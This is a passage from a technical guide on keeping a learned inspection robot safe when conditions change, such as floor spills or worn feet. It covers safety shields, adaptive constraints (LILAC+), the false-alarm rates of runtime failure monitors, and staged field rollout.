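Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a point robot and a car. They sampled new values of gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction for each episode. These values ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 during training; the hardest tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. The shield worked best with a training method that steers the policy away from high-cost actions. This combination generally balanced reward and safety better than six earlier methods, even though those methods were given the true hidden values. It made episodes take 5 to 45 per cent longer to compute.

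Each result is based on three training runs in simulation. The hidden values stayed fixed within each episode, so the tests do not show what happens when a robot steps from a dry floor into a spill.

The method also guarantees only that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, provided the model's errors stay within the margin with probability $1-\delta$ and a safe action always exists. The experiments set $\delta$ to 2 per cent, which would allow ten unsafe steps in each of the inspection robot's 500-step episodes.

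A robot can infer only what its recent motion reveals. Steady walking needs little grip, so the robot might cross a spill without slipping and keep using its dry-floor coefficients until the first hard stop. The shield usually checks only one or two decisions ahead, but the robot needs 50 decisions to stop on the wet floor. The shield's clearance would have to include the braking distance, which depends on grip the robot has not yet measured. Slowing down at any visible sign of liquid is a cruder method, but it takes effect earlier.

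### Forecasting change with LILAC+

LILAC+, the method in Tomashevskiy's paper on adaptive constraints, tries to tighten the limits before conditions change. It estimates the current context, meaning the conditions that affect dynamics, cost or the right choice of constraint, and forecasts the context some steps ahead. One set of constraints depends on these estimates. Another converts the remaining budget into a limit for each step, as described earlier. The third compares how quickly the robot would have to adapt with how quickly it can:

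$$\rho_t = \frac{v_t^{\text{req}}}{v_t^{\text{cap}} + \epsilon}, \qquad v_t^{\text{req}} = \frac{\text{predicted change in context over } H \text{ steps}}{H}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If friction will fall by 0.3 in the next ten seconds and the robot has coped with falls of at most 0.1 in that time, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 makes LILAC+ tighten its thresholds or rule out actions that lead towards the expected danger.

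In the simulated motorway merge, under the strongest changes in traffic, an agent without constraints averaged 165 violations. Fixed constraints reduced this to 4.8, and LILAC+ reduced it to 1.6 with 8 per cent less reward than fixed constraints. Fixed constraints achieved 98 per cent of the reduction achieved with LILAC+, so they are still worth using when an engineer has no time for forecasting.

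The detector in this experiment read the traffic conditions from the simulator, along with recent safety events. The result therefore shows what adaptive constraints can achieve when the robot is given the context, but not that a robot could detect a spill in time.

The adjustment-speed paper goes further, because its network infers the context from recent transitions. The paper sets the robot's capacity from past changes after which violations soon fell below a target. A low percentile of those changes is safer than a high one, which can overstate the capacity. Suppose an agent recovers from nine of ten small changes and five of ten large ones. The 90th percentile of the changes it recovered from is a large one, although it failed to recover from half of the large changes.

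With both a safety penalty in training and a shield, violations after a change fell from 6.9 to 4.4 per cent of steps. The shield alone did better on the worst bursts of violations and on later violations. But the conditions had a 50 per cent chance of changing at every step, so the 1,000-step window after each change contained about 500 further changes. Tomashevskiy therefore does not claim to have measured recovery from an isolated change. The paper also does not report task performance, so readers cannot tell how much the safety measures reduced it.

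A third paper, Tomashevskiy's *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), separates the effects of the components. Conditions had a 30 per cent chance of changing between episodes and stayed fixed within each one. The results are averaged across two learning algorithms, with three training runs each.

| Version | Collision rate | Average minimum distance |
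|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.5% | 19.4 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.7% | 27.5 |
| Constraint based on current context | 2.7% | 16.3 |
| With forecasts added | 2.0% | 15.8 |
| With forecasts and calibrated uncertainty | 0.2% | 13.8 |

Calibration, which makes the filter allow for a range of plausible contexts, reduced collisions far more than forecasting did. The full method also passed closest to other vehicles. That may be acceptable in traffic, but the inspection robot must keep its distance as well as avoid contact. Collisions also fell on other road layouts, though the figures given for a separate highway layout match the average of the merge results, so they may be mislabelled.

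All three papers have the same author and use the same family of driving simulators. Hardware results exist for related problems. Rapid motor adaptation infers conditions from a legged robot's recent motion, and SLowRL fine-tuned policies on a real Go2. However, the Go2 experiments corrected a mismatch with the simulator that existed from the start, not a change that occurred during operation.

### Monitors and false alarms

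A simple monitor compares each predicted next state with the measured one. In normal operation, about 5 per cent of measurements fall outside the model's 95 per cent range. Suppose that half fall outside it after a change. A monitor that checks blocks of ten decisions and raises an alarm when five or more measurements fall outside the range would detect the change in 62 per cent of blocks, but it would also raise about nine false alarms per shift. With blocks of 25 and a threshold of ten, it would detect the change in 89 per cent of blocks and raise a false alarm about once in 109 shifts. However, the larger blocks would mean a delay of half a second, the same delay that led to a violation in 4.9 per cent of changes.

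Real misses tend to cluster, so the actual false-alarm rate would be higher than calculated here. The team has to measure it during normal work.

More elaborate monitors look for signs that the policy is about to fail. Much of the evidence for them comes from policies trained by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called FIPER. It scores how unfamiliar the recent observations are and how much the policy's possible actions vary, and raises an alarm only when both scores are high over a short period. Engineers calibrate it on successful runs, so they do not have to make the robot fail.

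They tested it on three simulated tasks and two with real robots, which folded a rope and pushed a chair. The table shows averages over all five.

| Rule for an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive threshold | 91% | 65% | 30% of the time limit |
| Both scores high, stricter threshold | 72% | 84% | 47% of the time limit |
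| Either score high, sensitive threshold | 100% | 5% | 2% of the time limit |

The third rule catches every failure because it raises an alarm in almost every run.

Even the better rules would be hard to use in the plant. If 1 per cent of the inspection robot's 2,880 episodes per shift were going to fail, the sensitive version would catch 26 of the 29 failures but raise nearly 1,000 false alarms. The stricter one would catch 21 and raise about 460. Operators who see over 20 false alarms for every real one will soon stop responding. These rates come from short manipulation tasks that the researchers had deliberately altered, so a walking robot's rates could be better or worse.

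Römer and colleagues prove that the stricter threshold limits false alarms to a chosen probability, but only for successful runs in familiar conditions. The limit no longer applies when the robot or its surroundings change, which is when the monitor matters most. Even in familiar conditions, the ten calibration runs used for each real task are too few for this type of calibration to guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in 11.

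Sentinel, a monitor in Agia's dissertation, also needs no examples of failure. It checks whether the policy's successive plans are consistent, and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, the consistency check alone was 68 per cent accurate, compared with 78 per cent for FIPER.

A team cannot copy these monitors unchanged to a PPO policy. PPO policies often add the same amount of randomness to every action, so the spread of possible actions may carry no information about the situation. The score for unfamiliar observations should transfer more easily. Neither monitor reacts quickly enough to protect the first person who steps out beside a spill, so monitors can supplement the safety filter but not replace it.

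### Keeping the robot safe in the field

The inspection robot's team should freeze the policy's weights on site and let only bounded quantities, such as the estimated braking rate, change while the robot works. Engineers can retrain the policy elsewhere and test each new version before any robot runs it near people. This is slower than updating the weights on site, but the team always knows which policy is in use.

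Several logs together help to identify a change, as in this invented example:

| What the logs show | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance on a test strip grows over weeks | Worn feet | Replace them before the filter's margin is gone |
| Prediction errors in one joint on every floor | Damaged joint or motor | Take the robot out of service |
| Prediction errors in one aisle on every robot | Changed floor | Slow the robots there or close the aisle |
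| More stops per shift, with normal prediction errors | People cutting in front | Speak to the workers and recalculate the failure rate |
| More filter corrections after an update | Forgetting, or a new limit | Return to the previous version |

The test strip is cheap and needs no learned monitor. At the start of each shift, the robot brakes as hard as it can from 1.5 m/s on the same piece of dry concrete. With new feet, it stops in 19 cm. When the stopping distance nears 37 cm, the robot can barely achieve the 3 m/s² deceleration that the filter relies on, so the team might replace the feet at 28 cm. The test cannot detect a spill elsewhere, so the robot also needs the continuous checks.

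An alarm should first slow the robot, because slowing down helps in most cases and a false alarm then loses only time. On the earlier wet tiles, 0.43 m/s was slow enough to keep the required distance. If the errors continue, the fallback policy can take the robot to a place where it blocks nobody. The team has to test that fallback with the likely faults present, such as one weakened motor on a wet floor. If the robot cannot stand safely after a fault, lowering itself where it is may be the right response.

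While the cause is unknown, the team should narrow the operational design domain. Closing one aisle, lowering the speed limit or keeping people out at certain times may be enough to keep the rest of the approval valid. The team can restore the full domain once trials in the changed conditions support it.

The team repeats the earlier steps for every update. It reruns the old simulated conditions to check for forgetting, adds the new ones, and runs new hardware trials. For a failure-rate limit of 1 per cent, this means 299 trials without a failure. A change to the filter alone also requires new trials, because it changes the corrections made to the policy's actions.

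Even after these trials, the new version should not go to every robot at once. Suppose the plant has 20 robots and an update fails in 0.1 per cent of episodes, a rate so low that 299 trials could easily pass without a failure. The update would cause about three failures in the first shift if installed on one robot, and about 58 if installed on all 20. The team can start with one robot in an area without people, then let it work near trained staff, and then add the others in groups. Each stage should last long enough to include different floors, loads and times of day. The previous version stays on every robot so an operator can restore it without waiting for an engineer.
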